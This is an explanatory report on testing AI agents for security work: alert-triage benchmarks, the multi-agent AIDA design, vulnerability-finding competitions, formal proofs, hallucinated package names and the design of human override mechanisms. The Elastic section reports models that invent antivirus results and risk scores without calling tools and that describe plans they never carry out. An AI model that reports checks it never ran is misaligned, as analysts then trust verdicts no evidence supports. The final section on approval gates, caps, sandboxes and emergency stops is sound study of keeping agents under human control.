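| Self-Consistency | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| CoVe | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |
| AIDA | 7 (3.1%) | 12 |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest of the five methods, missed the fewest attacks. It also used the fewest tokens, about 5,000 per alert compared with about 33,000 for CoVe.

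All 225 attack alerts come from one campaign, and even CoVe escalated 67 of them, so an analyst using any of these methods would have had a chance to notice the intruder. The false-negative rate here measures how reliably a method classifies a single alert, which matters most for attacks that trigger only one or two alerts.

The methods often missed different alerts. All five dismissed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts, and only 32 were escalated by all five. A SOC that ran all of them and escalated whenever any one did would catch 199 attack alerts (88%), but it would also escalate 143 of the harmless alerts (14%). In the earlier example of a SOC with 9,990 harmless alerts a day, that rate would produce about 1,400 false alarms a day.

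### Why the methods missed attacks

ALERT-BENCH stores every search and its result, so Tsegai and colleagues could look for what went wrong in 6,235 investigations.

The clearest pattern is that agents dismissed a larger share of attacks when their searches found nothing. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. The agents apparently took "no records found" as a sign of safety, but in this sample it wasn't one. Across the five methods, investigations that found nothing led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 wrong ones. Attacks therefore made up 18.4% of the alerts dismissed this way, compared with 18.0% of all alerts in the sample, so these dismissals were no more accurate than dismissing alerts at random.

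Searching for longer did not reliably help. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when every search returned something, but only 11.9% after two empty results. This may be partly because some attacks leave few traces and are hard to judge regardless of the search method. But Direct-Prompt and ReAct differ mainly in how long they search, and they escalated similar numbers of the 120 attack alerts for which both found records (85 and 79). ReAct failed to find records much more often, which probably explains much of the gap in their escalation rates.

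Empty searches account for only 211 of the 602 wrong dismissals. In the other 391, the agent had found records but still dismissed the attack.

Reviewing the verdicts made them less accurate. Self-Refine corrected 16 verdicts but replaced 79 correct ones with wrong ones, and CoVe corrected 25 but broke 132. Self-Refine raised more false alarms, up from 8 to 65, whereas CoVe dismissed more real attacks, and the number it missed rose from 104 to 158. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the agent had retrieved no new record, so it was mostly reinterpreting what it had already seen. That fits the earlier point about repeated errors, since asking the same model again about the same evidence adds no information.

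The agents also required no more evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate one. The average number of tool calls before the two decisions differed by at most 25%. For four of the five methods, fewer searches had returned something before a dismissal than before an escalation (for ReAct, 0.92 against 1.24). More evidence would be preferable before a dismissal, because an analyst will look at an escalated alert and perhaps nobody will look at a dismissed one.

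### How AIDA works

AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) splits the work between three AI agents and one ordinary program, which share a record that they can add to but not overwrite. An alert goes through these steps:

1. The *Strategist*, an AI agent, reads the alert and requests searches, up to five in a round.
2. The *Executor*, a program without a language model, runs each search. It records whether the search found something, found nothing or failed.
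3. The Strategist commits to a verdict and cites the entries that support it. If it has used up its five searches, it must commit on what it has.
4. The *Adversary* sees the alert, the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It checks that the cited facts are really in the record. It may then object that some evidence contradicts the verdict, or that a specific piece of evidence is missing. It can't run searches itself.
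5. The *Judge* weighs the verdict and the objection against the evidence. It either decides or names the missing information and starts another round. After three rounds it has to decide.

The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To dismiss one, it needs either positive evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert. A search that finds nothing is not enough by itself. Unlike an abstention threshold, these requirements do not depend on a confidence score.

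The Executor also offers some protection against fabricated checks. If the Strategist cites a search that never happened, the record has no entry for it, and the Adversary has instructions to treat that as a critical problem.

On the same 1,247 alerts, again with GPT-4.1, AIDA dismissed 7 of the 225 attack alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other methods. Most of the additional alerts were attacks that the other methods missed, since only 12 of AIDA's 230 escalations were false alarms. The average alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents, so processing 10,000 alerts a day would cost roughly $1,100 per day.

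AIDA's searches also changed. It averaged 4.79 tool calls before dismissing an alert and 2.27 before escalating one. Only 10 of its 225 attack investigations ran into an empty result, compared with 97 to 208 for the other methods. Empty results were still dangerous, because AIDA dismissed four of those 10 attacks, compared with three of the other 215.

Tsegai and colleagues present AIDA as support for analysts and recommend human review of high-impact decisions. They did not test how analysts use its record or whether it helps them overrule a wrong verdict.

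### Where the improvement comes from

The Adversary and the Judge did not lower the miss rate in the main test. The Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's verdicts, all on harmless alerts that the Strategist wanted to escalate. This reduced false alarms from 43 to 12, but the same seven attacks were still missed. The option of another round had no effect either, because every investigation with GPT-4.1 ended in the first round.

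Separate review made 31 correct reversals and no wrong ones, which is still good evidence for it. That is far better than the results for Self-Refine and CoVe, and fewer false alarms leave analysts more time for real attacks. But this evidence is about false alarms, not the missed attacks in the headline result.

A smaller experiment points the same way. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with some of its roles removed on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them attacks:

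| Agents used | Attacks dismissed (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

Differences of one or two attacks mean little in a sample this small. The only statistically clear effect came from removing the Judge, which left the final decision to the Adversary and raised false alarms from one to nine. The full system missed as many attacks as the Strategist did alone and used more than five times as many tokens.

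A single agent missed about 7% of attacks here, while Direct-Prompt, also a single agent with the same model and the same searches, missed 40% in the main test. The Strategist can make more searches, and the Executor labels its empty results clearly, but the Strategist's instructions may matter more. They state that a missed attack is far worse than a false alarm, and that the Strategist should try other searches when the first ones find little. They also state that for scanning activity the alert's own content is often the only signal, so finding nothing else doesn't make the alert harmless.

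That last piece of advice suits this test very well, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts come from web scanning. The paper includes AIDA's instructions but not those of the five other methods, so it is unclear how much the same few sentences would have improved Direct-Prompt. A small experiment could test this. If those sentences account for most of AIDA's advantage, a SOC could add them to Direct-Prompt and get most of the benefit for about a fifth of the cost.

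### A rule number would have done as well

A bigger problem is that each alert includes the number of the detection rule that raised it, and that number alone identifies nearly all the attacks. Rule 31101 fires when a web server returns a certain type of error, and rule 31151 fires when one source causes many such errors. In the sample, rule 31101 raised 187 attack alerts and rule 31151 raised 33, and neither raised any harmless ones. A one-line program that escalated alerts from those two rules and dismissed everything else would catch 220 of the 225 attack alerts, or 97.8%, with no false alarms. AIDA caught 218 and raised 12 false alarms.

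The agents had no access to the labels, so they could not have known this. The program would also be of little use elsewhere, since ordinary broken links and faulty software can cause web server errors too. Triage is hard when the same rule fires on both attacks and routine work, and the sample contains almost no such cases. One rule about encrypted connections did fire on both, with 3 attack alerts among 276. AIDA missed all three alerts from the scan of other services, which are probably these three, and one of the two alerts about the attacker gaining administrator rights. It therefore missed four of the five attack alerts outside web scanning.

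Five alerts are too few to support a conclusion, as Tsegai and colleagues say. A SOC would care much more about an alert for an intruder with administrator rights, which is an emergency, than about one for a scan of a public web server, which happens all the time and usually doesn't lead to a break-in. The test provides almost no evidence about the more serious type.

Attacks are also far more common in the sample than in a real SOC. AIDA escalated about 1.2% of harmless alerts. In the earlier example, with 10 attack alerts among 10,000, the same error rates would produce about 117 false alarms and 10 real ones a day. The share of escalations that are real would fall from 95% to about 8%. The share of alerts escalated would also fall, from 18.4% to about 1.3%, which a team could handle.

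The team designed AIDA after studying failures on these same 1,247 alerts. They tuned its instructions on 170 others, but those came from the same four days on the same network. They then ran a fairer test, without changing the instructions, on a second recording in which the attacker also uploads a hidden control program, cracks passwords and steals data. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts there and raised two false alarms among 317 harmless ones. This is encouraging, but with only 20 attack alerts, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 24%. Tsegai and colleagues also give no results for the other five methods on that recording.

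In the one miss, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long scan, so the search returned just the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge saw the same thin evidence and agreed to dismiss the alert. A separate reviewer can catch bad reasoning, but it can't take into account evidence that no one has retrieved.

### Dependence on the model

AIDA's results vary widely with the model it uses. On the 300-alert sample, Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, matched GPT-4.1, with each missing four of the 54 attacks and raising one false alarm. Llama 3.1 8B, about the same size as Qwen3.5 9B, missed 49 attacks. Gemma4 31B missed none, but more than a third of its escalations were false alarms. GPT-OSS 120B, the largest of the five downloadable models in the test, missed 21 attacks.

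Extra rounds of investigation also had mixed effects. GPT-OSS 120B corrected seven wrong verdicts without changing any right ones to wrong, while Llama 3.1 8B corrected 18 but changed 33 from right to wrong.

None of these is a leading model of late 2026. Newer models might do much better with the simple methods, leaving less for AIDA to fix, or they might still treat empty search results as reassuring. The wide spread in AA-Omniscience rates is a reason not to assume that the most capable model is also the most careful.

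### The Oslo study and access to the raw logs

Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* describes a smaller experiment by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. They tested GPT-5-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Qwen3:30B and Gemma 3:27B on an older recording from the same series as ALERT-BENCH's. In the recording, an attacker explores a web server, guesses passwords and tries to get in.

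In the first version of the task, each model received a description of the alert and a summary of the network logs, and gave a verdict. No model recognised the attack in any of the cases, and Gemma classified every case as harmless.

In the second version, the same models followed a fixed procedure. One model chose from a short list of database queries the researchers had written in advance, and could add one query of its own and a text search. Another summarised the results, and a third gave the verdict or asked for more evidence. The models now recognised the attack 93% of the time on average, and GPT-5-mini did so in all 100 of its runs.

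Help Net Security attributes the difference almost entirely to the structure around the model. That seems too strong, because the two versions gave the models different evidence. The first supplied only a high-level summary, while the second let the models query the logs that showed the attack. A human analyst with only the summary might also have missed the attack.

All five methods in ALERT-BENCH had access to the logs and still missed at least 40% of attack alerts, so access alone isn't enough. The improvement may have come from the ready-made queries. People who knew the logs wrote them, so these queries were probably less likely to return nothing than queries an agent makes up. The experiment did not test the effect of the queries separately. The Llama result in ALERT-BENCH also suggests that a weak model can fail even in a carefully structured workflow.

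The models did less well on the harmless cases. GPT-5-mini labelled every one of them "uncertain", and the other models were cautious to varying degrees. If a SOC sends uncertain cases to a person, GPT-5-mini would send everything, leaving analysts with as many alerts to read as before. Dismissing whatever GPT-5-mini called uncertain would have perfectly separated harmless cases from attacks in this experiment, but nobody could safely adopt that rule in advance. The study also covers a single attack scenario with an artificial alert, so the 100 runs are better evidence of how consistent the model is than of how many different attacks it would recognise.

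### Testing for fabricated checks

ALERT-BENCH scores only the final verdict, so it can't detect when a correct verdict rests on a fabricated check. Elastic's evaluation records tool calls, so it can detect this. Elastic sells the platform and has an interest in showing that its agents work, although its stated aim is to compare the models that customers can use with them.

Elastic's test has 21 tasks built around one simulated break-in. They cover seven types of work, such as triage, searching for traces of an attacker and writing detection rules, with three progressively vaguer versions of each. In the first triage task, the model has to judge whether an attached alert is a concern. In the last, it is told about "noise" on a server and has to judge whether it is a real threat or a false alarm. More than two dozen models do all the tasks with live tools. Elastic removes the models' names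 from the results before a person or another model grades them.

Besides invented antivirus results, Elastic found models that made up a user's risk score instead of calling the tool that would have returned the real one. Others described an excellent investigation plan but did not carry it out. Some wrote automated procedures that read well but failed when Elastic ran them. Models ranked differently on different types of work, so a model that was good at open-ended searching could be mediocre at following a sequence of response steps.

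In its description of the method, Elastic names these failures but doesn't say how often they occur, and an average score can hide them. An unsupported answer is capped at 6 points, but a model that invented a check in one of 21 tasks and did everything else perfectly could still average 9.8 out of 10. That rate would be dangerous for a SOC that closes thousands of alerts a day, so buyers should ask for a separate count of invented checks.

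The two tests catch different errors. If an agent runs a search, finds nothing and closes the alert, its record contains a real tool call, so Elastic's cap would not apply and only a wrong verdict would lower its score. The simulation also always includes a break-in, so a model that treats every alert as an attack would reach the right verdict each time. The 21 tasks therefore give little idea of how many false alarms it would raise in ordinary use.

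### What triage benchmarks leave out

*LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* reviews four earlier security benchmarks and objects to nearly all of their foundations. It comes from SentinelLABS, the research arm of SentinelOne, another security vendor. Its main criticism is that the tests consist of isolated questions, while analysts work through queues of related alerts under time pressure and with incomplete data. None of the four benchmarks measures how long it takes to detect or contain an attack. All of them use language models to write questions or grade answers, sometimes models from the company whose products are being tested, and many results come from a single run.

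The benchmark closest to triage is Microsoft's ExCyTIn-Bench, in which an agent answers questions about eight simulated attacks by querying 57 tables of logs. The best model in the original tests scored 0.368 out of 1. SentinelLABS points out that the agent is given the questions and doesn't have to work out what to ask.

ALERT-BENCH answers some of this criticism. The agent decides what to look for, the scoring uses fixed labels instead of another model's output, and the results include confidence intervals. Other objections still apply. Each method ran once per alert, so the results don't show how often the same agent would reach a different verdict on a second run. The agent also judged every alert separately, whereas an analyst who had just seen 50 scanning alerts from one address would hardly need to investigate the next. Both the recording and its labels have been public for years,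 so the models' training data may have included them.

The small number of attacks is probably the hardest limitation to remove. If a system catches all $n$ independent attacks in a test, one can be 95% confident only that its false-negative rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that a system misses fewer than 1% of attacks would therefore take about 300 independent attacks with no misses. The 225 attack alerts in the main test all come from one attack, and the second recording adds one more attack.

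## Tests on vulnerabilities, software packages and threat intelligence

Testing a triage agent requires alerts that somebody has already sorted into attacks and harmless events. Many other security claims are easier to check. If a model reports a flaw in a program, a tester can run the program to see whether the flaw is real. If it names a software package or a CVE number, the tester can look it up. A summary of a threat report is harder to check, because someone has to read the report and judge whether the summary is fair.

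### Flaws that a crash can prove

Suppose a model reports that an image library writes past the end of its memory when a file states a false width. To prove this, the model has to supply such a file. A small test program, called a *harness*, passes the file to the library. A *sanitizer*, a set of extra checks compiled into the program, stops the program at the first illegal memory access. If the sanitizer detects the write, the flaw is real, even if the model explains it badly. If the sanitizer detects nothing, the flaw is unproven but may still exist.

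The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, relied on this kind of evidence, known as a *proof of vulnerability*. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the final in *SoK*. In August 2025, the systems of seven teams worked without human help for about 143 hours on open-source software in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. A proof of vulnerability earned up to 2 points and a patch (a correction to the code) up to 6. Wrong submissions reduced the score only slightly, so a system that was right only 40% of the time on a project lost 13% of its points for that project.

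A patch is harder to check than a flaw. A patched program can compile, stop crashing on the original file and pass the project's own tests while still containing the flaw. This would happen if the patch rejected only the exact width in the crashing file. The organisers therefore tested patches against the crash inputs from every team. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on automatic patching, reports that they also checked patches by hand after the competition.

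Together the teams found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, an announcement by the US health research agency that helped run the competition. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied 11 patches for real flaws. DARPA reports that the teams found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified", but the 68% is a share of all 63 planted flaws. The teams patched 80% of the 54 they found. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* had earlier used a total of 70 flaws, which gave 77% found and 61% patched.

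Individual submissions were less reliable than one would expect from these totals. Only 61.8% of Theori's proofs and 31.7% of its patches were correct. Fuzzing Brain got 80.0% of its proofs and 23.3% of its patches right, while most other teams exceeded 80% for proofs and 75% for patches. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low figures mainly to bursts of wrong submissions on a few projects. Without the penalty, Theori would have finished second. Outside a competition, the volunteers who maintain the software would have had to deal with the wrong patches.

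Even a valid proof can be of almost no use. One system broke down early in the final and then produced only crash inputs for a single flaw, more than 1,200 of them. A harness may also call a library in a way that no real program does, so a crash alone does not show that an attacker could cause it in practice.

The final also included 13 warnings, five of them false, in the style of a *static analyser*, a program that looks for flaws in code without running it. Team Atlanta, which won, and Trail of Bits confirmed a warning only if it matched a crash they had produced, and otherwise gave no verdict. Three other teams let a language model declare warnings false. Withholding a verdict seems better, because failing to crash a program does not prove that a warning is false.

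The finalists have since used their systems on other software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026 in a follow-up programme with prize money. FuzzingBrain, the project of the team with the least accurate patches, lists 62 discoveries, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36.

### Proofs that cover every input

A crash proves that a flaw exists, but millions of runs without a crash do not rule out flaws. A *formal proof* can rule out violations of a precisely stated property because it covers every possible input. Such proofs used to take experts years. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude has now proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem.

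The project started from existing *fuzz tests*, which run a library on large amounts of random input. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the team turned the expected outcomes of 239 such tests into mathematical statements. Each states that the program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for every input under 64 MB. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the proof checker Rocq verified them.

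OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the result was about 180 million lines of proof, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, writes of a billion. Nobody could read that much, but this isn't necessary because Rocq rejects a proof if Claude has invented a step. OpenNET adds that the work found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

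Rocq cannot check whether the statement is the one that matters. A library meant to verify digital certificates could accept every forgery and still satisfy a statement that it never crashes. The statements also cover only the parts of each library that the tests exercise, and they assume a single-threaded program on a model of a RISC-V processor. Leip (2026) writes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that x86 processors, which are used in far more computers, are harder to model. Leip's firm, Zellic, believes it has published the first proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux. Keles points out that proofs about compiled code remove the need to trust the compiler, but one still has to trust the models of the processor and Linux.

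The compression program lean-zip shows how a proved program can still fail. AI agents wrote it and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original, for data under 1 GB. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Claude tried to break the program with about 106 million test runs. The proved code had no memory errors. But a 156-byte ZIP file whose header gave an enormous size could crash the program, because nobody had proved anything about the code that reads ZIP headers. A similar file caused a memory overflow in the software that runs every program written in Lean, the language of the proof.

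A model that writes both the statement and the proof can hallucinate the statement too. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) give the example of a deliberately false claim that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$ (the correct value is 45). A model that translated this claim into formal language declared $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became provable.

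Tolmach and Klaus also cite a study in which 89.5% of an agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original text. Their firm sells verification and so benefits from doubts about fully automatic proofs, but these figures come from other researchers. Anthropic's project is less likely to have this problem, because its statements came from existing tests and its proofs are about the compiled program itself, not a model's description of it.

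### Names that a registry can confirm

Programmers build much of their software from packages, ready-made components installed from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). A model that writes code may recommend a package that doesn't exist. An attacker who learns the made-up name can register it and publish malware under it, an attack known as *slopsquatting*.

Spracklen and colleagues presented a large study of invented package names at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. According to Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), they had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 generate 576,000 pieces of code and checked the package names against registry lists. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the names and open models invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

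Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026. Between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they named did not exist. Commercial models had hardly improved, but the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, now matched them at 4.8%. None of the five is among the strongest models of late 2026, and all answered without looking packages up. An agent that searches the registry first might invent far fewer.

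The ranking depends on the measure. GPT-5.4-mini gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions, so it had the highest share of invented names but the lowest share of answers containing one (2.15%).

Errors in checking package names led Churilov to lower every model's rate of invented packages by about a fifth after publishing earlier versions of the paper. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Churilov removed 296 of the 1,394 supposedly invented packages after a second check. In 189 of these cases the code was correct, because a Python program can load a package under a different name from the one used to install it. Another 51 cases involved packages that already existed but were missing from an outdated list. For the new count, Churilov queried the live registries with two methods on two different days.

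The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Once an attacker registers an invented name, that name passes a lookup. This seems to be rare so far. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names, at least one of them with malware. But the models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), which tested small models run locally, found that half of their hallucinated names already existed on PyPI as low-quality or lookalike packages. Churilov's rates exclude names that already existed, so they probably understate how often a model recommends the wrong package.

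Checking package names with a second model is only a partial safeguard. All five models in Churilov's test invented the same 104 package names, so none of them would reliably catch another's mistake on those names. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. A better check would also cover the package's age, its publisher and whether it does what the programmer needs.

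CVE numbers have the same weakness. CVE-2021-44228 is a real and very serious flaw in Log4j, a logging component for Java programs. If a model attributes a break-in to this flaw on a server that runs no Java, the number, description and severity will match the vulnerability database, but the claim will still be false. Someone also has to check whether the server runs an affected version of Log4j. A missing entry does not prove that the model invented a flaw, since new flaws may not be listed yet.

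### Threat reports and attribution

*Threat intelligence* is information about attackers, such as which groups are active, whom they target and what tools they use. Much of it comes in long reports, which a model can summarise. The summary may leave out an important qualification or name a culprit without supporting evidence.

Suppose a report states that the malware used in an attack resembles the work of group A, but that another group may have copied it. The model cites the report for the claim that group A carried out the attack. This claim would pass a simple lookup because the report exists and mentions group A, even though the report does not support it.

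One common remedy for hallucination is *retrieval*, in which the system searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages. Another is to require a citation for every claim. Software can then check that each source exists and contains the quoted words, but a person still has to judge whether those words justify the conclusion. Checking citations also does not detect information the model left out.

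Woo plans to test retrieval from vulnerability databases and malware reports as a remedy, and to measure whether analysts' trust in a model matches its accuracy. Woo cannot yet show how much retrieval or citations reduce omissions and fabrications. To measure omissions, experts would have to list in advance what each summary must contain, and they might well disagree about what to list for attribution.

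### When the tool's assurance is false

Retrieval helps only if a model uses correct evidence and notices when evidence is wrong. Liu and Gao (2026) tested both in *Trusting the Tool*, using 916 pairs of functions (short sections of a program). Each pair contained a vulnerable function and its patched version. Models had to label each function vulnerable or safe, in most cases with notes from a static analyser that Liu and Gao had built.

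Some notes were true. Others were false assurances that a vulnerable function contained the safety check it lacked, or false alarms that a patched function lacked a check it contained. The code available to the model disproved both. One false assurance was that line 12 made sure a number was not negative, but line 12 was only the instruction "return -1". The study covered 11 model configurations and 16,572 verdicts.

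True notes raised accuracy by only two percentage points, which could be chance. False assurances had a larger, harmful effect. The model deepseek-chat recognised 75% of 83 vulnerable functions when it had true notes about the relevant lines, but 64% when it had false assurances about the same lines. False alarms, which were meant to lower accuracy, instead raised the model's accuracy on patched functions from 67% to 79%.

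This is probably because an alarm makes the model look for the supposedly missing check, which it then finds, while an assurance gives it a reason to stop looking. In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Empty searches may have affected the triage agents in ALERT-BENCH similarly.

Accuracy alone can hide this effect, because some models call nearly everything vulnerable and a false alarm can't push them much further. Liu and Gao therefore measure how far each kind of false note moves verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes:

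$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta_{\text{as}} &= P(\text{safe} \mid \text{false assurance}) - P(\text{safe} \mid \text{true notes}) \\
\Delta_{\text{al}} &= P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{false alarm}) - P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{true notes}) \\
A &= \Delta_{\text{as}} - \Delta_{\text{al}}
\end{aligned}$$

The first line uses vulnerable functions and the second uses patched ones. For deepseek-chat, false assurances raised the share of "safe" verdicts by about 11 percentage points, and false alarms lowered the share of "vulnerable" verdicts by about 12, so $A$ is roughly 0.23. A model that followed both kinds of note equally would have $A = 0$.

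Liu and Gao then wrote down their prediction and tested it on seven models they had not used before. The models' average score was 0.16, and six scored above 0. False assurances made four models miss significantly more flaws, by 13 to 19 points. All the models came from Chinese companies, so the size of the effect in models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is unknown.

They also tried eight ways of presenting the notes. The table gives the share of vulnerable functions that a model recognised despite false assurances, for the two most promising remedies:

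| Remedy | Model and sample | Without remedy | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | deepseek-chat, first sample | 64% | 82% |
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | deepseek-chat, new sample | 38% | 45% |
| Check the notes in a separate step | deepseek-chat, new sample | 54% | 66% |
| Check the notes in a separate step | qwen-plus, new sample | 78% | 84% |

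Rewording seemed to help a lot at first, but most of the gain disappeared on new code, and the rest could be due to chance. Printing the cited line of code next to each note did not help either, even where the line contradicted the note. The separate step, in which the model first checks each note against the code, worked better. A second request then lists the notes that the code contradicts and asks for the verdict. This clearly improved deepseek-chat's results, though it still missed about a third of the vulnerable functions. The gain for qwen-plus could be due to chance.

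When Liu and Gao examined the separate check with deepseek-chat, it rejected 76% of the false assurances and only 2% of the true ones, but it also rejected 45% of the true warnings. A company that used it to delete warnings would lose nearly half of the correct ones. Using it to question assurances seems much safer.

These false assurances were also relatively easy to refute, because the model could read the relevant code. A real analyser may be wrong about something that depends on code elsewhere in the program. If an antivirus engine reports that a file is clean, an agent may have nothing to read that could refute the result. It would then need a second source, such as running the file on an isolated machine.

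## How human override mechanisms are built

Some hallucinations will get past all of these checks, and a person can stop them only if the system is designed to allow it. Designers have to decide which actions require a person's approval, what that person sees, and what happens when nobody responds.

Asking a human to approve every action works badly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, a programming agent, accept 93% of its permission requests, and that so many requests lead to approval fatigue. The 93% figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the requests are probably harmless.

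### Sorting actions by harm and reversibility

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a gate that blocks whatever a rule forbids, runs whatever a rule allows and sends the rest to a person. The rules depend on an action's impact (how much damage a mistake would do) and its reversibility (whether anyone can undo it). In a SOC, the sorting might look like this:

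| Action | Harm if wrong | Can a person undo it? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the logs | Almost none | Nothing to undo | None |
| Isolate an office laptop | One person can't work | Yes, within minutes | Act at once, review afterwards |
| Isolate a payment server | Lost sales | The connection comes back, the sales don't | Approval, or a partial block |
| Dismiss an alert | A missed attack | Only if somebody looks again | Strict evidence rules and spot checks |
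| Wipe a disk | Lost data and evidence | Only from a copy | Copy first, then ask two people |

A vendor can't fill in this table for every customer. In *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One*, Badlani and Bansal (2026), who work in security at two software companies, give the example of cancelling a user's login credentials. This is easy to undo if software issues new ones automatically, but practically irreversible if a replacement takes a support ticket and two working days.

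Badlani and Bansal count alert triage among the reversible actions that a machine can handle alone. That seems too generous, because a wrong dismissal is hard to undo. They partly make up for it by recommending that analysts also see a representative sample of the alerts the machine has handled.

Designers can often make an action easier to undo. An agent can quarantine a suspicious file instead of deleting it, or disable an account instead of removing it. This uses a little extra storage and works at any hour.

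### What each mechanism does when nobody answers

The table lists the main mechanisms. Many systems combine several of them.

| Mechanism | Trigger | What the person sees | If nobody answers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | The agent proposes an action that needs permission | A request to approve or refuse | Nothing happens | The attack spreads in the meantime, or the reviewer approves without reading |
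| Two-person approval | The action is permanent or very costly | The same request, sent to two people | Nothing happens | Both people trust the same wrong summary |
| Veto window | The agent announces an action | A notice with a countdown | The action goes ahead | Nobody sees the notice |
| Limit on access | The agent tries something outside its permissions | Usually a log entry | The attempt fails anyway | A broad permission includes a dangerous action |
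| Protected-asset list | The agent selects a listed machine or account | An alert, but no automatic action | The asset stays connected | The attacker uses that asset |
| Cap on actions | The agent reaches a set number, such as five isolations an hour | A notice that the agent has paused | The agent stays paused | A real outbreak exceeds the cap |
| Staged rollout | The team introduces a new agent or task | The agent's proposals next to the team's decisions | The agent gains no new powers | Good results on old cases don't carry over to new ones |
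| Emergency stop | A person or monitor notices a problem | The agent's status and current actions | The agent carries on | The stop comes too late or interrupts a change halfway |
| Rollback | Somebody discovers a wrong action | A history with an undo option | The action stays in force unless it expires | Some effects have no undo |

The right length for a veto window depends on how fast attackers move. Badlani and Bansal cite the security firm CrowdStrike, which found that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they controlled to another. The fastest case took 27 seconds. A ten-minute window is therefore short enough for the average attack but far too long for the fastest.

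Two-person approval helps most if the reviewers judge independently. If each misses 20% of wrong requests, both will miss only 4%. But if they read the same misleading summary, they may well make the same mistake, and both could miss close to 20%. A second reviewer also adds delay. If each reviewer answers within ten minutes 80% of the time, both do so only 64% of the time, so two-person approval is better suited to wiping a disk, which can usually wait, than to containing an attack.

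Limits, lists and caps work even when no one is monitoring the system. A triage agent with read-only access can't disable an account, whatever it hallucinates. Huang and Zhou recommend nested limits, starting with a sandbox (an enclosed environment for the program), then restrictions on file and network access, then caps on requests and spending. A permission can allow more than it appears to. When a user turns on Claude Code's auto mode, the software drops any earlier rule that lets the agent run arbitrary Python programs, since such a program can do almost anything.

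A cap protects against a sudden burst of errors, such as one caused by a faulty software update that makes every laptop look infected, but it does much less against errors that occur at a steady rate. The 99% accurate system in the earlier example made about 100 wrong containments a day, or roughly four an hour, so a cap of five an hour would let most of them through. In a real outbreak on 40 machines, the same cap would leave 35 of them connected. An agent that reaches its cap should therefore pause and call a person.

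In a staged rollout, the agent starts in what Badlani and Bansal call shadow mode. It recommends actions but doesn't take them, and the team compares the recommendations with their own decisions. Once the agent is accurate enough on one type of alert, it may act alone on that type only. Shadow mode quickly shows how many false alarms an agent raises, because harmless alerts are plentiful. Missed attacks are harder to measure, because most organisations would need years to see enough real attacks.

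### Why stopping is not undoing

An emergency stop prevents only the steps an agent hasn't taken yet. If the agent has already deleted a file, the organisation can recover it only from a copy made beforehand. If the agent has told 5,000 customers that criminals stole their data, the messages are already on other companies' servers. The organisation can send a correction, but it can't make customers forget the warning.

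Stopping an agent partway through a task can make things worse. Suppose an agent is replacing a firewall's rules, and a person stops it after it has removed the old rules but before it has added the new ones. The network is now unprotected. A report by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) on AI safety research and the management of agents describes a remedy from Google Cloud, the "undo stack", which groups related actions so that a person can reverse them together. In the firewall example, this would restore the old rules.

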